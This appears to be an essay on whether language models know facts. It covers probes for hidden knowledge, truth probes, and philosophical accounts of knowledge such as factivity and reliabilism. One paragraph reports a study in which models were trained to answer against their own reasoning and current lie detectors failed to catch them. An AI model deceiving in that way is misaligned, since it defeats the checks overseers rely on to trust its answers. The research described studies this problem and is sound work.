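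By default, models do not make the best use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that models trained to think still recall more when prompted to think step by step, and that further training on factual questions can make them better at retrieving what is stored in their parameters. A model may therefore come to answer some benchmark questions that it now seems not to know the answers to, without learning any new facts.

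### Right answers that never appear

Calderon and Yona judged models by what they wrote. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at the activations as well, and defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For any question, they pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

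The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output, such as the probability that it would write the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions. If K is higher with the internal score than with any external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

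One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
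| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them puts only three pairs in the right order, because "BMW" ranks above both right answers and "Volvo Buses", one of the right answers, ranks last. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. The model wrote "BMW" most of the time and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

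The researchers asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score beat every external one for all three models and all four subjects, by 40 per cent on average (57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama). For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the researchers counted only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

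The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on answers the researchers had already marked and the external scores were not. The probe also succeeds only in ranking answers against each other. In the Volvo example, even the best answer scored below 0.5, so a user who treated the scores as probabilities would reject all six answers.

The hidden knowledge also does little to improve the model's answers. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 1,000 answers that the model had written, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32 per cent only when they added the official answer to the list, which requires already having that answer.

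### What does a probe detect?

Other researchers have trained probes to detect truth in general. They feed a model statements labelled true or false, record its activations at the end of each statement, and train the probe to predict the label. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated one such experiment on a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained without the experiment's scientific statements classified them correctly 81 to 83 per cent of the time.

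Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is below chance. They trained new probes on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements was still only 53 to 60 per cent. A probe that detected truth would also work on negated statements, so these probes had detected something else, which correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

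They also tried a method that needs no labels. It looks for any feature of the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since one of the two must be true and the other false. The probes found such features, but these usually just showed which sentence contained a "not", and accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent.

Better data may not solve the problem behind these failures. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, printed in textbooks and easy to confirm online. A probe that detected whether most people believe a statement would therefore score about as well as one that detected whether it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann add that accurate predictions can come from a source that holds no accurate beliefs. If an uncle is always wrong about share prices, his nephew can forecast them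 well by predicting the opposite of what he says, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts.

Later work has answered part of the criticism. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers call true negated statements false and false ones true, but probes on middle layers handle them well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with classifiers that see only the wording. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording-only classifiers scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. That is hard to explain unless the activations contain something close to truth. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion.

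Models may not have a single signal for correctness. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for one in several small models and found nearly unrelated patterns for science questions and for questions about common misconceptions. Servedio et al. (2025) object that many earlier results rest on artificial statements, and that a model's own false statements are harder to tell from true ones.

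It is also unclear whether probes add anything to what the output already shows. Carmichael (2026) studied 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* and found that, on average, 60 per cent of the probes' signal disappeared after controlling for the confidence of the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how well a program could separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, activations scored higher than the output alone by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the question did, a difference that could be due to chance.

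These effects are much smaller than the 40 per cent in *Inside-Out*. The experiments are not quite comparable, because Gekhman and colleagues ranked rival answers to the same question, while the later researchers mostly sorted answers to different questions. Still, the newer results make it unwise to assume that a model typically encodes the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

Probes also cannot yet show what a model takes to be true when it answers otherwise. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to give answers that contradicted what they had concluded in their thinking. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

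### Recognising a name

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why correctness is so hard to detect. An answer's correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the model's activations need not represent it. But they must contain some trace of the choice to answer or abstain, because the model's own calculations determine that choice.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found one feature that was active for names the model had facts about and another that was active for names it did not. "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men* activated the first, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second. The same two features responded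 this way to basketball players, films, cities and songs.

When the researchers also strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the one for familiar names and asked about a player who did not exist, it made up details about him. These features therefore affect whether the model answers. Few experiments with truth probes have shown that what the probe detects affects the model's answers in a similar way. The researchers found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled when the assistant declined to answer, so post-training seems to have given an existing signal a new use.

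Experiments in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that features leading to "I can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks something, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of him. When the experimenters strengthened the "known answer" features, it named sports apparently at random, including chess. These features are only part of the mechanism, since the changes had to be very large to have an effect, and strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan.

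The signal responds to the name and not to the particular fact, so the model can hallucinate. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that other people wrote. Recognising Karpathy's name weakened the features that would have made the model abstain, and it made a plausible guess. When the experimenters suppressed the features for familiar names, the model eventually declined to answer.

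Models also contain a fairly clear signal of where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes that identified with high accuracy whether a model had taken an answer from a supplied text or from its parameters. Models made more errors when they used the wrong source, but using the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

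### Is an encoded fact a known fact?

A false answer does not show that a fact is missing, since the same model may answer correctly if a user reverses the question, lets it think or shows it a related passage. Whether the model knows a fact that it encodes but does not produce depends on how knowledge is defined. Under the definition in *Inside-Out*, Gemma 2 fully knows who makes the Volvo bus, because a probe can rank the correct answers above the wrong ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which shares some of the same researchers, defines knowledge in a way that excludes this case, because the model can't answer the question. Neither definition requires justification or belief, so a model that meets both for a given fact may still lack what philosophers mean by propositional knowledge.

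The case that a model knows a fact is strongest when thinking is enough for it to recall the fact. Most people would say that someone who has a name on the tip of their tongue, and comes up with it a minute later without help, knew it all along. A model that finds the Boardwalk by first recalling other facts about Oasis has done something similar, provided it did not invent those facts.

If a model produces a fact only after being given 100 words of the original Wikipedia text, the case that it knows the fact is weaker. Similarly, some people can give the next line of a song only if they hear the line before it. They have retained something, but they can't use it to answer a question or draw a conclusion, which is a large part of what knowing a fact is good for.

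Facts that only a probe can reveal are even weaker candidates for knowledge. Someone who has learned to count a tree's rings can tell its age from them, but nobody thinks the tree knows how old it is. A probe likewise needs researchers who already have enough right answers to train it. Radford's Albert thought he was guessing the date of Elizabeth I's death, but he gave the right date when asked, whereas Gemma 2 never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

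A defender of hidden knowledge could reply that people still know things when they cannot express them, as someone asleep still knows the capital of Australia. But the sleeper would say "Canberra" if woken and asked, whereas Gemma 2 was already responding to a plain question.

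## Can a false output count as knowledge on any definition?

On nearly every account of knowledge, including reliabilism, virtue epistemology and Williamson's, a false output is not knowledge, because nobody can know something false. If a small model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, that output is not knowledge, even if it sounds confident and the model gets 99 capitals in 100 right.

Ordinary speech also seems to treat knowledge as requiring truth. Hannon (2013), in *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, observes that "I believe so, but perhaps I am wrong" sounds fine, while "I know, but perhaps I am wrong" does not. People also take back a claim to know something once it turns out to be false, and say they only thought they knew.

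A few philosophers have nonetheless argued that people can know some falsehoods. Others argue that falsehoods can lead people to knowledge or understanding. On that view, a false output could be useful without itself being knowledge.

### When people say they "knew" a falsehood

Hazlett's *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* (2012) defends an argument from everyday speech first published in 2010. Its main example is a sentence adapted from a magazine: everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, until two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that bacteria cause them. Hazlett thinks most people find this sentence acceptable, and that the best explanation is that it is true. If so, the ordinary word "know" requires belief and good grounds, such as a reliable way of forming the belief, but not truth.

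Hazlett then has to explain why "know" usually suggests truth. Suppose a detective asks what the FBI has found out about a bomb, and a colleague replies that the FBI knows it was homemade. The detective will conclude that it was. Hazlett compares this with a local who tells a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner. The driver assumes it is open, because otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it, but the local's statement is true even if the station is shut. "Know" might suggest truth in the same way without requiring it.

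Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, objects that a speaker can normally cancel a suggestion of this kind, as when someone says that they drove home in rush-hour traffic but that it was very light. But "They know the bomb was homemade, but it wasn't" sounds like a contradiction. Hazlett replies that a speaker need only be able to cancel the suggestion in some conversations, and that the ulcer sentence cancels it. The detective wanted to hear about the bomb, not the FBI's state of mind, so the answer may sound wrong only because it is irrelevant.

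Another of Turri's examples is harder for Hazlett to explain. Two terrorists working under cover built a bomb in a sophisticated facility and made sure the FBI had good grounds for thinking it was homemade. One asks what the FBI has learned, and the other answers, "They know the bomb was homemade." The answer is relevant to the question, and it can't mislead anyone, since both of them know where the bomb came from. It still seems false, as it should if knowledge requires truth.

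The ulcer sentence also has a rival explanation, which Hannon takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. Speakers sometimes describe a situation as it looked to someone in it. "He gave her a diamond ring, but the diamonds turned out to be glass" is acceptable, even though the stones were never diamonds. Likewise, "everyone knew" may mean that everyone thought they knew.

In *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, Buckwalter (2014) tested this explanation in five experiments. One question asked whether the ulcer sentence means that everyone "thought they knew" or "really did know", and Hazlett reports that the great majority chose "thought they knew". Hazlett objects that people may have heard this as a question about what causes ulcers, and points out that they split about evenly over a similar sentence with "learned". The objection weakens the experiment, but the example of the two terrorists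 doesn't depend on that experiment. On balance, the evidence favours the usual view that "know" requires truth.

Turri adds that the dispute may matter less than it seems. People sometimes say that the ancients knew the Earth was flat, but nobody says they knew it was *true* that the Earth was flat. If "know" has a looser use, philosophers can study "know it's true" instead. Someone who asks a model for the capital of Australia presumably wants the stricter kind of knowledge.

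Even if Hazlett's argument is accepted, very few hallucinations would count as knowledge. Knowledge would still require belief and good grounds, and DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did not come from a reliable process. The best candidate would be a false answer from a model that usually gets such questions right, provided the model has beliefs at all. Even then, Hazlett's conclusion is about the everyday word, and Hannon notes that Hazlett leaves open whether knowledge, as epistemologists understand it, requires truth.

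### Answers that are close enough

Turri later questioned the truth requirement on different grounds. In *Knowledge and Truth*, Buckwalter and Turri (2020) argue that it leads to scepticism, because many beliefs are only approximately true and so strictly false. They propose that such a belief can be knowledge if it is close enough to the truth for practical purposes. A child in a maths lesson could then know that pi is 3.14, but an engineer guiding an aircraft over a vast distance could not.

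The same two philosophers tested whether other people agree, in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth* (2020). They gave 829 people short stories in five settings. In one, an engineer called Drew has to use the length of a foundation that measures 9,910 inches. Drew uses either 9,910 or 9,905, and the job requires either the exact length or a figure within 10 inches of it. Participants rated their agreement that Drew knows the length, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings across all five settings:

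| Answer given | Exact answer needed | Approximate answer good enough |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6.32 | 6.14 |
| False | 3.35 | 4.41 |

When an approximation was good enough, people on average leaned slightly towards saying that someone with a false answer had knowledge. In a second experiment, participants chose between "knows" and "only thinks he knows", so nobody had to choose "knows" just to describe how things looked to the character. The main result was the same.

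The average of 4.41 is barely above the midpoint of 4 and well below the ratings for true answers. The wording also does not specify what Drew is supposed to know. A participant may have meant that he knows the foundation is *about* 9,905 inches long, which is true. Baumann (2021), in *True Knowledge*, distinguishes knowing something approximately from knowing that something is approximately so. Only the first would be an exception to the truth requirement. Littlejohn, in *Knowing the facts, alternative and otherwise*, also argues that examples of approximation do not refute the requirement.

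Michael Shaffer's *Can Knowledge Really be Non-factive?* (2021) raises a logical objection, which Baumann restates. Suppose a physics student, Ann, uses 300,000 kilometres per second as the speed of light, although she is aware that the real figure is 299,792.

1. If approximations can be knowledge, Ann knows that light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second.
2. She also knows that this is strictly false.
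3. She therefore knows that light does not travel at 300,000 kilometres per second.
4. If she puts the two together, she knows that light does and does not travel at that speed.

In standard logic anything at all follows from a contradiction, so Ann could go on to "know" any proposition she liked by deducing it.

Baumann considers avoiding this problem by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge, one of exact truths and one of approximations. Ann would then have one kind in step 1 and the other in step 3, so she could not combine them in step 4. But Baumann asks what would then stop someone from inventing a third kind for lucky guesses. It seems better to say that a useful approximation is like knowledge in some respects.

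If Buckwalter and Turri are right, some false outputs could be knowledge, as long as the model or its user meets the other conditions. Testers make a similar allowance when they mark answers. SimpleQA Verified, for instance, accepts a slightly wrong figure for the number of UN Volunteers. But the allowance covers only near misses, which excludes errors such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia or inventing a book title.

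### A false premise with a known conclusion

Most philosophers once assumed that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. In 2005 the philosopher Ted Warfield offered counterexamples. In one, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker double-counted someone who changed seats, and only 52 people are there. The premise is false, but surely the speaker knows that there are enough handouts. In another, someone looks at a watch that reads 2:58 and concludes that they aren't late for a meeting at seven, though the time is 2:56.

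Smith, in Gettier's story about the Ford, also reasoned from a false premise to a true conclusion, but he did not gain knowledge because his conclusion was true only by coincidence. The speaker's conclusion, by contrast, would have been true even with a much larger counting error. The handouts would run out only if the speaker overlooked 48 people, which is very unlikely in a small room.

Some philosophers reply that the speaker's knowledge comes from another belief, that there are *about* 53 people in the room, which is true and is enough to support the conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether that knowledge comes from the false count, but neither says that the speaker knows there are 53 people.

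A reader could use a false output in the same way. Someone who reads that there were 8,333 UN Volunteers in 2019, which is about 50 too many, might correctly conclude that there were more than 8,000. Whether the reader knows this depends on how the model made the error. If it had rounded or slightly garbled the official number, the case would resemble the miscount. If it had made the number up, it could as easily have written 3,000, and the reader would be right by luck.

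DeepSeek-V3 gave both 3 July and 15 June as Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. A reader who concluded from 3 July that he was born in the second half of the year would have been right, but the same reasoning from 15 June would have led to a false conclusion. People who miscount a room's occupants tend to be off by one or two, whereas a hallucination may be off by any amount and gives the reader no sign of how much.

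### Falsehoods that help people understand

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher of science and art, argues that good science is full of statements that scientists know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law works well at ordinary pressures. It predicts that a mole of any gas at 0°C and normal atmospheric pressure will fill 22.41 litres, and a mole of carbon dioxide actually fills about 22.26. Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, the ideal gas law is a lasting part of a physicist's understanding of gases.

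Elgin also applies this to learners. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong if "apes" means the kinds alive today, but understands more about evolution than a child who thinks that humans have always existed. A language model that tells a ten-year-old that humans descended from apes may therefore help the child understand evolution, even if the claim is inaccurate.

None of this makes the false statement knowledge. Elgin's claim is about understanding, or how well someone grasps a whole subject. She does not hold that physicists know that molecules take up no space. Some of her critics add that physicists' understanding depends on related truths, such as that many gases behave almost as the ideal gas law predicts.

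Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know what it leaves out and when it fails, for example at very high pressures. A reader who takes a hallucination for fact has no such information. A lawyer who cites an invented court case will be in trouble, although the case may make a legal principle easier to grasp.

### What a community accepts

Sociologists often use "knowledge" for whatever a community accepts and passes on, whether or not it is true. This lets them study how medieval and modern doctors came to their views without first deciding who was right. Hazlett suggests that many everyday uses of "know" for falsehoods have this sense. In this sense, medical knowledge in 1975 included the claim that stress causes ulcers, and people say that this knowledge has improved since.

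In the sociological sense, a false statement can be knowledge. A model trained only on books from before 1980 would probably blame ulcers on stress, and its answer would accurately reflect the medical knowledge of the time. But this sense has little to do with whether an answer is right, which is the question a user faces when reading it. It also excludes most hallucinations, since no community accepts a birthday that a model has just made up. If enough websites copied the date, it might become "knowledge" in this sense while remaining false.

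Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, use a new word, "knowledgeS" (short for simulated knowledge), for the structured text that models produce. Their definition does not mention truth, so a fluent false answer seems to qualify as easily as a true one. But they deny that any knowledgeS is knowledge in the traditional sense, because in their view models have neither beliefs nor justification.

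### Five definitions for language models

The most direct attempt to apply theories of knowledge to language models comes from Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*. They noticed that computer scientists often write about what models "know" without defining the word, and adapted five definitions from philosophy:

| Definition | Philosopher | A model knows that p when |
|---|---|---|
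| True belief | Crispin Sartwell | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false |
| Justified true belief | Robert Nozick | p is true, the model believes it, and the model or its reasoning can be interpreted well enough to supply a justification |
| Knowledge bank | Timothy Williamson | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
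| Virtue | Linda Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness leads it to do so |
| Prediction | J. L. Austin | the model probably passes the true-belief test, both for p and for relevant things that follow from it |

"Belief" here means high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. A model that strongly favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" and every other city therefore counts as believing that Canberra is Australia's capital. Whether this should be called belief is a separate dispute.

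Only the knowledge-bank definition clearly allows a model to know something false. Fierro and colleagues describe an extreme reading on which the whole model is the bank, so the model knows whatever it outputs. The small model would then know in one run that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and in the next that Sydney is.

This reading conflicts with the formal version of the definition, which no longer requires knowledge to be true but still requires it to be consistent. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai can't all belong to a consistent body of knowledge. Counting everything a model outputs as knowledge would mean dropping the consistency rule too, and "know" would then mean only "output". Fierro and colleagues similarly recommend other definitions because this one does not distinguish knowing from believing or asserting.

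On a more modest reading, the bank is a separate part of the model that stores its knowledge. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found such a part in an ordinary model, though some researchers had added one. In one of these systems, an extra component records the model's earlier answers and helps keep new ones consistent with them. But consistent answers can still be false, so this reading also needs another way to keep errors out.

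The definition also doesn't match Williamson's view well. He claims that knowledge can't be analysed, which does not imply that a model knows whatever it has stored. Nozick is better known for the idea that knowledge "tracks" the truth than for defending justified true belief. The five definitions are therefore better judged as proposals about language models than as summaries of these philosophers' views.

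### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues applied some of the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to test whether it knew that platypuses are mammals. They told the model to be truthful and selected the most probable token at each step.

Llama-3 correctly answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that they have fur, which follows from their being mammals. But when the researchers asked about eggs, it answered that mammals do not lay them and that platypuses do. Those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the first answer, so the model fails the true-belief definition.

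Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model knew platypuses are mammals on the justified-true-belief definition, because it gave correct steps when they asked it to explain its answer. It listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, such as warm blood, fur and milk, and added that they belong to a small group of egg-laying mammals. The researchers caution that someone has to check such steps before they can count as a justification. A correct explanation also does not show that the model used the same reasoning when it first answered.

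Llama-3 also met the prediction definition, because that definition tolerates a few errors. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is wrong about platypuses and echidnas but right about almost all mammals, so it rarely leads to a false prediction. The researchers did not run a test for the virtue definition, but they suggested tracing an answer to its source in the training text and using a probe to check whether the model can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

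The failure on the true-belief definition depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. The sentence may instead describe what is typical, as when people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins do not. On that reading the answers do not conflict. The step-by-step explanation supports this reading, since it says that *most* other mammals give birth to live young. The definition also requires believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, which no person could do, since that would include every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

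If "mammals do not lay eggs" means that no mammal lays eggs, it is a fluent but false output. The definitions based on true belief, justification and virtue all rule it out as knowledge because it is false. Under the prediction definition, it is a tolerable mistake by a model that does know that platypuses are mammals. The extreme knowledge-bank reading is the only one on which Llama-3 knows that no mammal lays eggs.

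### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited mainly through academic mailing lists and personal contacts. Of these, 50.4 per cent identified as philosophers and 36.2 per cent as computer scientists. The researchers asked them to imagine that a scientist had proved that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and then to rate statements based on the five definitions on a scale of 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

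| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge bank | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Both groups rejected the only definition under which a false claim can count as knowledge. This is only indirect evidence of their views on false knowledge, because the claim that Bacon wrote *Hamlet* is true in the imagined case. The ratings for true belief are also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire did not explain that this definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from p. Philosophers who objected to it may have had a simpler version in mind.

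Most respondents did not rule out knowledge in non-human entities. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists said that such entities cannot know anything, though some of the others may have been thinking of animals. Respondents were more divided on whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. Among philosophers, 33 per cent wanted a different definition and 30 per cent wanted the same one. Among computer scientists, 44 per cent wanted a different definition and 34 per cent wanted the same one.

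The groups differed more sharply over language models:

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear, thought it had no right answer or gave some other reply. The sample is small enough that a few people could change the results. With about 38 computer scientists, the difference between 34 and 31 per cent is one person, and the 11 per cent of philosophers who said yes were about six people. The respondents were also volunteers, who may have had stronger views on the subject than their colleagues.

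Fierro and colleagues published the survey in November 2024, so the answers about "now" concern models that recalled far fewer facts than those of 2026. Better models might change some of these answers. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that current models did not have knowledge, and 33 per cent said that language models could not have it even in theory, so at least a fifth held the first view but not the second.

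## Is a reliably correct answer enough for knowledge?

Knowledge requires more than truth, and for language models reliability is an obvious candidate for the further requirement because evaluators can measure it. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 87 per cent of the time when it gave a definite answer to a specialist question in AA-Omniscience, and leading models almost always name the capitals of present-day countries correctly.

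Most theories of knowledge also require belief, and whether models have beliefs is a separate dispute. If they have none, then on these theories they know nothing, however reliable they are. Whether reliability is enough for knowledge still matters for a reader who believes what a model writes, and it would matter for a model that did have beliefs.

### The case for reliability

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) looked for what unjustified beliefs have in common. People form them through wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, while eyesight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified when the process that causes it is reliable.

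This theory explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away has more justification for believing that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it in the far distance, and eyesight is more reliable at 30 yards. The theory also explains how a belief that could not be false can still be unjustified. Goldman imagines a man called Nelson who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of a muddled argument. Muddled arguments usually lead to error, so Nelson's belief is unjustified.

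On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it can't defend it. Many people who know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 have forgotten where they learned it. Their belief is still justified if they learned it in a reliable way and have remembered it since. Similarly, a model answering from its parameters usually can't trace the answer to a document, but that alone doesn't rule out knowledge.

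Memory can only preserve what goes into it, however. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones. A model that perfectly reproduced its training text would be reliable in roughly this sense. Its statements about Australia, or any other subject, would be only as accurate as that text.

Goldman accepted that a justified true belief might not be knowledge, as in Gettier's stories. Others made reliability part of the definition of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Frank Ramsey proposed in 1931 that knowledge is belief that is true, certain and reliably obtained. In 1973 David Armstrong compared such a belief to the reading of a good thermometer. He held that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is knowledge only if the laws of nature guarantee its truth.

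### Norman, Truetemp and the thermometer

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be irrational. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) retells BonJour's story of Norman, whose clairvoyant hunches are always right. Norman has never checked them and has no evidence for or against the idea that he has this power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

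BonJour argues that Norman's belief about where the president is is unjustified, even though it comes from a reliable process. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so, and his belief about the president is no better founded. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the hunch.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example uses a machine instead of clairvoyance. A surgeon secretly puts a device in the brain of a man called Truetemp. A sensor on his scalp measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the correct figure. In Beddor's version, Truetemp suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes this without checking, and he is right. Lehrer denies that the belief is justified. People can't normally judge the temperature to half a degree, and Truetemp has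 no reason to think he is an exception.

An ordinary thermometer is just as reliable. It reads 98 when the temperature is 98, and would read something else if the temperature were different. People might say that it "knows" the temperature, but few mean this literally. Reliabilists can reply that their theory applies only to beliefs, and a thermometer has none. But Truetemp is in effect a man with a thermometer in his head, and he believes its readings. If belief were all that the thermometer lacked, Truetemp would have knowledge, but many philosophers think he doesn't.

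A model that correctly gives the heating value of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton resembles Truetemp. Training has made it likely to produce that figure, but it may have no evidence that the value is 24.8 rather than 25.3.

### How reliabilists reply

One reply is that BonJour asks too much of Norman. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against theories like reliabilism depends on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. A reliabilist could then say that Norman is careless but still has knowledge.

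Goldman later suggested that people call Norman's belief unjustified because they keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and judge a belief by which list its source seems to belong on. Clairvoyance sounds like other supposed psychic powers, which many people distrust, so they reject Norman's belief even though the story says his hunches are always right. This explains the judgement without showing that it is correct. It also works less well for Truetemp, because people have no existing opinion about thermometers in the brain. On Goldman's view, judgements about language models would vary from person to person. Someone who has used a good model for a year may trust it, while a lawyer who once cited a case that a chatbot invented may not.

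Jack Lyons adds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Truetemp's device fails this test because a surgeon installed it ready-made. A model's factual recall might pass, since it comes from training within a design that the developers fixed in advance. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a clairvoyant species with one member who was born without the power but gained it from radioactive waste an hour later. Her beliefs seem to him as justified as her relatives'.

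John Greco requires the process that produces a belief to be a stable part of the believer's character and to fit with their other ways of forming beliefs. Norman's hunches don't seem to respond to evidence against them, so they fit poorly with his other abilities. This condition would also count against a model that gives the right answer when asked where Oasis first played but not when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

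The most convincing reply is that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. Goldman argued in 1986 that if Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that he had unexplained beliefs that turned out to be true. Philosophers call evidence that removes a belief's justification a defeater. Beddor tests the idea with a clairvoyant baby who senses from his cot that his father is in the kitchen, but has had no time to notice such a pattern. Beddor thinks the baby's belief is justified, which suggests that Norman's is unjustified because he ignores the evidence against it.

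Reliabilists still have to explain defeaters in terms of reliability. Suppose Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery, and an attendant wrongly tells her it is white and lit by red lamps. Her eyes are as reliable as ever, but she is no longer justified in trusting them. Goldman proposed that a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available, such as trusting the attendant, that would have removed the belief. But if the curator then tells Dina that the attendant has confused two exhibits, she regains some justification for believing that the sculpture is red. Trusting the attendant is still a generally reliable process available to her, so Goldman's rule wrongly implies that her belief remains unjustified.

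Juan Comesaña combines reliabilism with its main rival, evidentialism, by requiring that a reliable process also be based on some evidence. Norman's belief does not meet this condition because it simply appears in his mind. A model that answers after reading a relevant document would have a better claim to meet the condition than one that answers from its parameters alone.

These replies keep the link between reliability and justification, but on most of them reliability alone is not always enough. A person must also have no good reason for doubt, and perhaps must have some evidence. Models may be closer to the adult Norman than to the baby, because their training text includes many reports that language models make things up.

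### The generality problem

How reliable a process is depends on how one describes it. Goldman pointed out in 1979 that a description can be so narrow that it fits only one occasion, in which case the process is either always right or always wrong. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed this into the generality problem. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. One could describe the process Smith uses as perception, vision, vision in good light, or the ability to recognise maples at that distance. Each has a different success rate, so reliabilists need a way to choose between them.

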